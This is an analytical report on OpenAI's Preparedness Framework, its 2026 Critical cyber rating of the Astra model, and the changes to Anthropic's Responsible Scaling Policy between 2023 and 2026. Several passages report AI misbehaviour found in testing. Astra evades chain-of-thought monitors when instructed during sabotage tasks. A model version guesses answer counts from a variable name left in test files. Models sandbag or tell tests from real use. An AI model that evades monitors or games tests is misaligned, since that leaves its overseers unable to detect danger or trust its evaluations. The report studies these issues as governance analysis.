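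The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July as part of "streamlining" before its share sale. An OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Engadget apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) for inaccurate information in the article's first version. OpenAI said that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness.

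Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, points out that OpenAI does not dispute the report that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for separate areas of risk, and that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. The two accounts differ over whether people who work under separate leaders, with no head of preparedness, still form a team. OpenAI can reply that Jain oversees all three areas, but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work, whereas the head of preparedness was responsible only for these areas.

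The post had seen turnover before. Aleksander Mądry, who set up the team in 2023, moved to another research job the following year, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. By August 2026 Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety, had also left, along with the company's ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar. None of these changes breached the framework, which does not assign the Preparedness team a role by name. Google's break-up of its Responsible Innovation team is a close parallel. Both companies continued the work but reassigned it, and outsiders could not easily tell whether anyone had lost the authority to object.

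### From warning to release

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. It had reached that conclusion the night before. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger encryption of the model weights, and monitoring whenever Astra acts as an agent. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

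On 18 August, OpenAI announced a wider slowdown. For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of other jobs involving Astra. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

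*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes OpenAI's new monitoring system. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). If they find something suspicious, more powerful automated systems examine the model's reasoning and actions. When these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored model. That is a large amount, but it is less than a fifth of all the company's computing power, the share that Constantin's phrase "a fifth of the machine" might suggest.

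The same day, OpenAI said that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release and to reflect the abilities of future models. Reporters took this to mean a rewrite. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the change to models approaching critical thresholds that were only hypothetical when OpenAI wrote the framework.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model to do so. It also judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which cleared the model for release. The large training run, meant for future versions of Astra, had resumed on 28 August. OpenAI planned to make Astra generally available but limit its most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then to people doing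 defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning, as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". The limits on access therefore applied to certain abilities, and ordinary users could use the rest of the model. With GPT-2, OpenAI had staged the release by size, giving everybody a weaker model first.

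OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the evidence for the rating. In the most realistic tests, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard tools, and then supervised without offering ideas. The model broke through the defences of a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

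Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's and Irregular's results may be consistent, since they came from different targets and test conditions. Together they show that the rating required judgment even though the threshold was described fairly concretely.

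### How far the threshold bound OpenAI

OpenAI described Critical cyber capability in April 2025, almost sixteen months before it had a model that might qualify. It then applied the description to its own flagship, which took time and computing power. It told the public within a day, although the framework requires disclosure only for major deployments, so OpenAI could have waited until launch. OpenAI did none of this with GPT-2, when it decided what was too dangerous after seeing the model.

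The rating was also fairly strict. One way to reach the threshold is to attack "many" hardened critical systems without human help, but OpenAI's published expert tests centred on a browser and an operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra fell just short. OpenAI did not, which is good evidence that the threshold affected its behaviour.

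OpenAI arguably did not fully follow its framework, which required it to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI continued any work on Astra that met its new controls. It has two defences. First, on 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and the framework calls for additional safeguards when a model is merely forecast to reach that level. Second, OpenAI listed the new controls that same day, so it could argue that it had specified adequate safeguards immediately and needed to pause only work that did not meet them.

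Both defences are reasonable readings of the text, but they leave OpenAI with great freedom. After it had the model, the company wrote the standard, decided that the model met it, and released the model, all within four weeks. It published descriptions of the safeguards, but no standard for the Critical level like the one the framework has for the High level. It had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Instead, it announced the update when Astra was already close and released Astra under the old text. "Expect" is weaker than "promise", so this was not exactly a breach, but updating the framework first, as planned, would have let outsiders judge Astra by a rule that predated it.

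The threshold may not have caused the training pause. On 18 August OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra findings as reasons for slowing down, but told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later it wrote that it had paused for two weeks "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its training systems. It had also stopped many research jobs that could run code or reach the internet immediately after the break-in. The accident seems to have contributed to the pause at least as much as the rating did, although the framework did not list accidents as a trigger.

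Altman's explanation was looser than either. He wrote that "we always said we would take action if we felt" that capabilities were outpacing safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That describes a company using its discretion, much as it did in 2019, even though the framework was supposed to replace that discretion with a test.

Outsiders have the most difficulty assessing whether the safeguards were good enough. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests designed to get around its safety training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face test with tempting targets placed nearby. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how this test related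 to Astra's training, and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

OpenAI also disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Much of the monitoring relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that Astra did this under instruction and otherwise breaks fewer rules than GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable, even though one of the main safeguards had become less dependable with Astra, the first Critical model. It did not say how much weaker the monitoring would have had to be for it to conclude otherwise.

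It is also unclear who gave the answer. In its four announcements about Astra between 7 August and 3 September, OpenAI did not say what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether Altman followed the recommendation, or whether the board's committee reviewed the decision. The framework requires OpenAI to publish its reasoning for a release, but not the views of the people who took part in the decision.

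OpenAI also chooses the tests. For Astra it retired two of its three tests for Critical biological capability and introduced three new ones, with pass marks that it called preliminary. Astra stayed below the mark on all of them. Dropping the old tests did not help Astra, which scored 0% on one and 11% on the other, against warning marks of 30% and 90%. OpenAI had found that some versions of the model could use the name of a variable left in one test's files to guess how many answers were right. It also consulted 14 outside experts about the new marks. These details are reassuring, but the arrangement still depends on the company acting honestly.

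On balance, the threshold was more effective at alerting OpenAI to the danger than at restraining its work. Because OpenAI had described the ability in advance, it had to look for that ability and classify it as Critical when found, which no company had to do under the principles of 2018. OpenAI decided how much work to stop, and when to resume it, as it went along.

Rewriting the framework at this point could strengthen or weaken it. The changes OpenAI announced in August, which include more monitoring and stronger evidence of good behaviour during training, are stricter than the old text. But a rewrite could also remove the instruction to halt, which OpenAI has now found burdensome. OpenAI had not published a new framework when it released Astra, and the system card still relied on the April 2025 thresholds even after its revision of 29 September.

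## Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 19 September 2023, when no other developer had a frontier safety framework. The policy applies only to catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Within those limits, it is far more specific than anything companies published between 2016 and 2019. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework that two of its main internal documents had parallels in Anthropic's policy.

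### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the American government's biosafety levels, which set stricter precautions for laboratories handling more dangerous biological material.

| Level | What the model can do | Security required to train and store it | Safeguards required to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing catastrophic; for example, a chess program | None | None |
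| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Protection against opportunistic thieves | A usage policy, a published description of the model, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help | Criminal hackers are unlikely to steal the weights, and states could do so only at significant expense | Expert testers fail to get dangerous help; software detects misuse; staff repair weaknesses promptly |
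| ASL-4 | Left for later | Left for later | Left for later |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2 and thought other companies' leading models probably belonged there too.

The two right-hand columns deal with separate dangers. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without Anthropic's filters, so the security measures had to be in place before Anthropic trained a model at that level. The safeguards against misuse could wait until just before anyone, including Anthropic's own staff, used the model. If either set of measures was not ready, Anthropic had to pause training or delay the release, a duty it kept until 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this commitment perhaps "the most notable aspect" of the policy. The company also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford a pause, which matters because a company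 is unlikely to pause if doing so would bankrupt it.

Anthropic itself pointed out a weakness in the comparison with biology. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that scientists have already studied, but nobody had built an ASL-4 model. Anthropic compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it". It therefore defined only the levels it expected to need soon, and promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

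As far as the documents show, none of this came from corporate AI principles. Besides the biosafety levels, Anthropic credited Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR, for the general idea of such a policy. It also credited government proposals and took its security measures from a then-forthcoming RAND report on protecting model weights. It did not mention any company's principles. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, and some of them may have had in mind the conditional promise in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, but that is a guess. The older corporate practices appear mainly at ASL-2, where Anthropic listed things it was already doing. One of these, publishing a description of each model, resembles the documentation Mittelstadt had asked for in 2019.

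### The testing schedule of version 1.0

Serious tests took too long for Anthropic to run continuously, so a model might become dangerous between one test and the next. To reduce this risk, under version 1.0 Anthropic would test a model whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold, even in the middle of training. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without any improvement in methods, so a more efficient training method raises it too. Anthropic also aimed to design the tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from becoming dangerous.

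Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute. The alarm should go off at 10 units, a sixth of 60. If Anthropic tests the model at 9 units, the alarm doesn't go off, and the next test is due at 36. That test sets off the alarm while the model is still well below the danger point of 60.

The worst case is a test just before the alarm level, at slightly under 10 units, with the next test at slightly under 40. In general, if the danger begins at D, the alarm level is D/6, and the model that sets it off has at most 4 × D/6, or two-thirds of D. Training can then grow by another half before the model becomes dangerous, which gives the testers time to finish while training continues. The schedule works only because the sixfold buffer is larger than the fourfold gap between tests. With a threefold buffer, the alarm level would be 20 units, and a model that Anthropic had tested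 at 19 would next be tested at 76, when it was already dangerous.

Anthropic also had to test every three months, because a finished model can become more capable when people find better ways to prompt it, fine-tune it or connect it to other software. Anthropic later explained that it chose a fixed interval because it had no good way to measure these improvements. The arithmetic therefore accounts for growth in training much better than for new ways of using an existing model.

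Anthropic published five sample tasks for testing autonomous behaviour. Each would take a human expert about two to eight hours, such as breaking into a deliberately flawed service or adding a feature to open-source web software. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because Anthropic thought somebody could easily improve on a 10% success rate. The warning threshold was passing half the tasks, which meant three of the five, so a model could reach it with only three successes in fifty attempts. For biological weapons, Anthropic was still developing its tests with outside experts and published nothing comparable.

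If a test indicated that a model might be close to the next level's threshold, and that level's security was ready, Anthropic would put the security in place and continue training. Otherwise it had to pause and find out whether the model was close. If the test had been too sensitive, Anthropic could write a better one, but it had to update the policy before resuming. If the model was close, training had to wait until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights, and a group including the chief executive and the head of security would consider deleting them.

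### Karnofsky's argument for if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky argued for this kind of promise in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He had helped develop the idea in 2023 and had privately encouraged companies to adopt it, so he was not a neutral observer.

Karnofsky observed that people who disagree sharply about when AI will become dangerous, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what a company should do if it does. Those who expect dangerous models next year can support an if-then commitment because it will soon require strong safeguards, while those who think such models are decades away can support it because, until then, the company will have to do little more than run the tests.

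His worked example concerns a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If a model's advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer must release the model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Until the developer can do both, it should neither release nor keep the model.

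An if-then commitment addresses Mittelstadt's complaint that developers had no proven way to turn a value into a decision. The company decides what it will do before it knows which of its products will suffer, whereas a general promise to avoid harm leaves it free to argue about each new model, usually when the model is finished and the sales team is waiting. The company can also plan for the conditions it has set. Karnofsky cited Anthropic's report that several of its teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3.

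If-then commitments do less to address Mittelstadt's other complaint, that people disagree about what words like "fairness" mean. Karnofsky's compromise is between people who make different predictions but want the same thing, and almost everybody wants to keep biological weapons away from terrorists. People who disagree about whether a company should help an army choose targets don't share a goal, and a conditional promise would not give them one. Karnofsky also thought the method unsuitable for harms that build up through many small incidents. The method's success therefore depends partly on the frameworks covering a narrow set of risks.

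He also did not expect voluntary promises to restrain companies competing for large profits, and he thought regulation would eventually have to replace those promises.

### Who decides, and who can object

In version 1.0, Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to ensure that the company followed the policy and report to the board every quarter. But that version did not specify who would decide questions such as whether an alarm had been too sensitive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October as version 2.0, named the decision-makers. Staff write a report on what the model can do and, if it needs stronger protection, another on the safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on each report.

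If they decide to go ahead, they must first send their decision and the reports to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company that Anthropic set up to hold it accountable. Neither has to approve the release. The board could presumably still stop it, but Anthropic set no minimum notice period. The board has more power over the policy itself, which Anthropic can change only if the board approves after consulting the Trust.

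The Trust was also meant to influence Anthropic by choosing directors. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, TIME had reported that the Trust would appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic's website still listed only four directors.

Naming two decision-makers improves on Google DeepMind's "appropriate governance function", because outsiders at least know who is responsible. But the same officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it where it is unclear, approves training and releases under it, and hears complaints that the company has broken it. Anthropic did not require the officer to be independent of the people who build the models.

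Those complaints come from employees, who can report possible violations anonymously. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to send complaints about the officer's conduct to at least one director. It did not mention the same route for complaints about the chief executive, who makes the decisions jointly with the officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Google's 2018 principles gave employees no comparable channel, since they named no one to receive complaints. An internal channel is still weaker than a petition in one respect, because management can ignore a report that nobody else knows about.

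### Four shortfalls and a looser schedule

Along with version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of its compliance with version 1.0. The review listed four shortfalls, which are still on the company's updates page, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the sample autonomy tasks without updating the policy, though one reading of the text required an update. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or try several times. In one subject area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to provide the sixfold buffer.

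The three-day delay is trivial, but it could be identified only because the policy set a deadline, and Google's 2018 principles set none. Omitting the techniques was more serious because every later step in the policy relies on tests that do not underestimate the model's capabilities. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. Outsiders could not independently check this judgment, and probably would not have known about the shortfalls if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

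Anthropic then changed several of the rules it had found hard to keep. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. It stopped specifying its tests in advance. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, explaining that the science of testing was "not currently mature enough" to predict how large a margin it had or needed. These reasons are believable, and a company should change a rule it finds does not work. Anthropic also concluded from the review that it needed a better process for tracking its own compliance.

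Version 2.0 was stricter in one important respect. A model had previously stayed at ASL-2 until a test indicated that it needed a higher level, but now Anthropic had to make the case that the model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed that threshold. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model would reach it by doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by speeding up progress so much that effective compute rose about a thousandfold in a year, compared with an average of about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024.

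Anthropic also changed how its policy treated competitors. In a footnote to version 1.0, it refused to count other companies' models when judging how much danger its own added, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It allowed itself to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In version 2.0, it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if any rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar clauses.

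| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 | Version 2.2, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to run full tests | Fourfold growth or three months | Fourfold growth or six months | Fourfold growth or six months |
| Safety margin | Sixfold | No fixed size | No fixed size |
| When protection must rise | A test goes off | Anthropic cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold | Anthropic cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold |
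| Preparing for ASL-4 | Define the abilities and tests before training an ASL-3 model | Define the thresholds before releasing an ASL-3 model | Review all thresholds when raising safeguards |
| Insiders whom ASL-3 security need not stop | None specified | Highly sophisticated employees working for a state | Anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights |
| A careless rival | No excuse outside an extreme emergency | May justify lower safeguards | May justify lower safeguards |

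### Activating ASL-3

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had put under ASL-3 protection. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that the model needed this protection, but could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to obtain a biological or similar weapon. Opus 4 clearly did better than its predecessor on tasks related to such weapons, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. According to Obsolete, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that someone could try to synthesise "something like COVID" and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible.

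Anthropic called the step precautionary, which is fair, since it had started preparing before it knew how capable the model would be. But the policy also required it. According to *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company must apply the higher standard if it has "not yet determined" that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. The shift in the burden of proof that Anthropic had made seven months earlier therefore mattered, because under the 2023 rule it could have waited until a test result triggered the higher standard.

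Anthropic based the safeguards on the assumption that a novice would need the model's help repeatedly to make a biological weapon, because the work takes a long time and many steps can fail. A single forbidden answer would be of little use, so Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get around a model's protections, and did not try to block every fact that anyone can look up. Separate AI models check users' questions and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of exchanges, at first only those about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and expected to strengthen its defences within days or weeks of a discovery.

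To protect the weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. The most unusual one limits how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. A large model's weights take up so much space that a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, and the unusual traffic may reveal the theft. Anyone who wants access to the weights also needs a second person's approval. Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or in related jobs, and reported that 5.2% did.

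On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic made the security standard easier to meet. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) no longer requires protection against any "sophisticated" insider, meaning an employee who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Previously, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

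Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model. It also argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. The second argument is not convincing, because a single employee could steal the weights and publish them, giving large numbers of people an unprotected model. The employees Anthropic excluded are also the best placed to do this. In its report on the activation, Anthropic warned that stolen weights would give attackers "persistent and unfettered access", which its account of the danger depends on.

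Anthropic published the change and its reasons before the release, and controls such as the second person's approval make theft harder for insiders too. Anthropic may also be right that the overall risk was small. But the timing was bad, because Anthropic narrowed the standard the week before it had to meet it, which gives outsiders good reason to wonder whether it could have met the old one.

Anthropic had also dropped its 2023 promise to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of it, before training an ASL-3 model. It withdrew the promise in version 2.1 on 31 March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities do not develop in neat levels and that it made more sense to review all the thresholds whenever it raised safeguards. When Obsolete asked about the promise, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the formal process for changing it. Anthropic later added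 that the current policy defined ASL-4 thresholds. It did, but without the detailed warning tests promised in 2023. The redline and changelog recorded the change, but the summary on the main web page did not mention it clearly.

The board had to approve these changes, and Anthropic had to publish them before they took effect. By contrast, Google followed no published procedure when it deleted its list of banned applications. Anthropic's procedure made the changes visible but not difficult to make, although difficulty matters more to someone relying on the promise.

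### Can anyone measure a threshold?

All of this depends on knowing roughly what a model can do. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer argue that developers do not know this nearly well enough. They published the paper through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, though in their own names. They believe that superintelligent AI would most likely bring disaster given the field's present understanding, but their objection does not require that belief.

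They point out that a test shows the least a model can do. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or someone may later find a better technique. A sufficiently capable model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It would be most able to do so after a large jump in ability, when the tests matter most. Tests therefore can't fully support Anthropic's statement that a threshold "tells us when we need to upgrade our protections".

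Thresholds also cover only the dangers that somebody has identified. Anthropic left extremely persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that poor understanding is a reason for more caution. They also object that Anthropic dropped its promise to plan for a pause, a promise that no other framework they examined had contained. They want companies to estimate the total risk, including risk from unidentified dangers, state how much risk they will accept, and stop if the estimate exceeds that level. They note that NASA often publishes such estimates.

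Supporters of thresholds had already conceded part of this. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it was "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models". Karnofsky thought it would probably never be possible to fully rule out a dangerous ability. Evaluators work around the problem by setting tasks that are easier than the real one. If a model cannot answer an examiner's questions about biology, it is unlikely to guide a novice through making a weapon. Anthropic also tests versions of the model without safety training, so that refusals do not hide an ability.

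The best answer to the charge of overconfidence is the release of Opus 4, when Anthropic was unsure which standard the model needed and applied the stricter one. The Carnegie Endowment offers Karnofsky's reply to the concern about unforeseen dangers, which is that many different threats call for the same protection. Strong security for the model's weights, for instance, helps regardless of what a thief intends to do with them.

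Both replies have limits. Easy tests are useful only while models fail them. Once a model passes, the testers know that it can answer questions but not whether it can help make a weapon, and the harder experiments that might show this are slow and expensive. Doubt also cannot lead to caution if a model successfully hides an ability, because the testers would have no doubts. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

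Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but acknowledged that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, which was close to what the policy would have required if the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic could again take the precaution without settling the question. It could not do this indefinitely, because at some higher threshold the required safeguards would not exist yet, and the cautious response would be to stop.

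The demand for numbers is harder to judge. Anthropic abandoned its sixfold buffer within thirteen months because it could not measure the buffer. An estimate of the total risk is much harder to make, so one could conclude that it would be almost worthless. Collman and his co-authors would say that Anthropic should have published its uncertainty about the number instead of removing it, since even a guess gives others something to criticise and improve. They are right that a company that continues has implicitly judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it states a figure.

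But their proposal would give up what Karnofsky valued most in if-then commitments, which was that people could act together without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Deciding whether the total risk is too high requires rough agreement on that likelihood. If-then commitments work as long as everyone can accept the same test of whether the condition has been met. If tests become less reliable as models improve, people who disagree about the likelihood of a catastrophe will also disagree about what the tests mean, and under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer settle that disagreement.

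## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its own commitments

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to stop if a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, removed that promise. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for if-then commitments before he joined Anthropic, led the rewrite. He had been pressing for the change inside the company for about a year, so Hegseth's ultimatum to Amodei over military use, also on 24 February, is very unlikely to have caused it.

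### The old duty and the new plans

In version 2.2, Anthropic called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 omits this sentence and divides the main content into two lists, one of what the company plans to do regardless of other developers and one of what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the second list unilaterally.

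The two lists differ most for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a state could not steal or misuse it, that no employee, including the chief executive, could do so either, and that the model has not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all its critical development work, test Claude's behaviour systematically, get better at finding jailbreaks, and publish the results. It could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends, a situation in which the new policy, unlike the old one, does not require a pause.

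| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | No general duty to pause |
| ASL-3 protections already in place | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Protecting the weights against states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's work | Anthropic must show how it has reduced the risks | No threshold at this level |
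| Effect of rivals' conduct | Careless rivals may justify lower safeguards | Careful rivals, or a clear lead, may require higher ones |
| Going ahead because rivals pose the same risk | Acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act | Explain the decision publicly, with approval from the board and the Trust |

Williams and Freund published their assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, through the research institute GovAI but in their own names. They point out that Anthropic changed the starting point for future protections without weakening any already in place. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could lower if a rival was careless. It now starts with looser ones and will raise them if its rivals raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

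The two arrangements may lead to much the same result when Anthropic knows what its rivals are doing. Usually it doesn't, because companies keep their unreleased models secret. In that case Anthropic is now free to go ahead, whereas before it was still bound by the strict rule. In 2024 the company had moved the other way on its own models, treating doubt about a model's abilities as a reason for more protection.

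Anthropic abolished the entry-level researcher threshold at an awkward time, two weeks after reporting how hard it had become to rule out that its models had reached it. Abolishing it saved the company little work, but Anthropic was changing a rule just as the rule was about to apply, as it had with the security standard in May 2025.

Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with cyber operations, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new text and guessed that Anthropic now thought these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. About six months later, OpenAI gave a model its first Critical rating, for cybersecurity.

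### Promises that depend on competitors

In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic made three commitments that apply only in particular competitive situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which in February meant models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. The last row of this table describes a situation the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
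|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | No rival will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All close rivals are careful | Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its protection is at least as good as theirs |
| One rival has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
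| A close rival is careless | | Nothing specific |

If Anthropic were eight months ahead, it would have to spend as much of that time as necessary on making its model safe. This commitment could be valuable, but it would end once a rival had nearly caught up, even if the model was not yet safe. It also applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" about other companies' secret work, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether it applies.

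The promise about careful rivals no longer applies if even one developer near the frontier is careless. Anthropic itself judges whether its rivals are careful enough, as OpenAI does under its 2018 Charter.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out a missing case, in which Anthropic faces a strong competitor with worse safety measures and has no significant lead over it. He thinks Anthropic will most likely be in this position, and he presumes that it would then proceed. But the board and the Trust must both approve if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models pose the danger anyway. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide by themselves.

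In April, Anthropic added to the appendix that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix did not cover. Anthropic (2026) described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. Every company is free to pause, but the added sentence makes it a little harder for Anthropic to claim later that its policy gave it no reason to stop. However, nobody could prove that the company had failed to strongly consider pausing.

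Anthropic has also revised the definition of "highly capable", which changes when the two promises about delay begin to apply. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons plausibly related to AI doing the research.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If training compute normally triples in a year and methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9, so the threshold is a gain of about 81-fold in one year. Anthropic compares the actual pace with both the pace it would have expected and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research.

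The threshold excludes the important case where AI only offsets a slowdown in human research. If human researchers were running out of ideas and would make only half their usual progress alone, AI that restored the old pace would double the speed of research, but it would not reach the threshold because overall progress would be steady. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is weak evidence of that. The reasoning is sound, but Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and two important promises now depend on it.

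### Why Anthropic thinks it cannot pause alone

Anthropic justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all showed restraint, but restraint by one party achieves little or backfires. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

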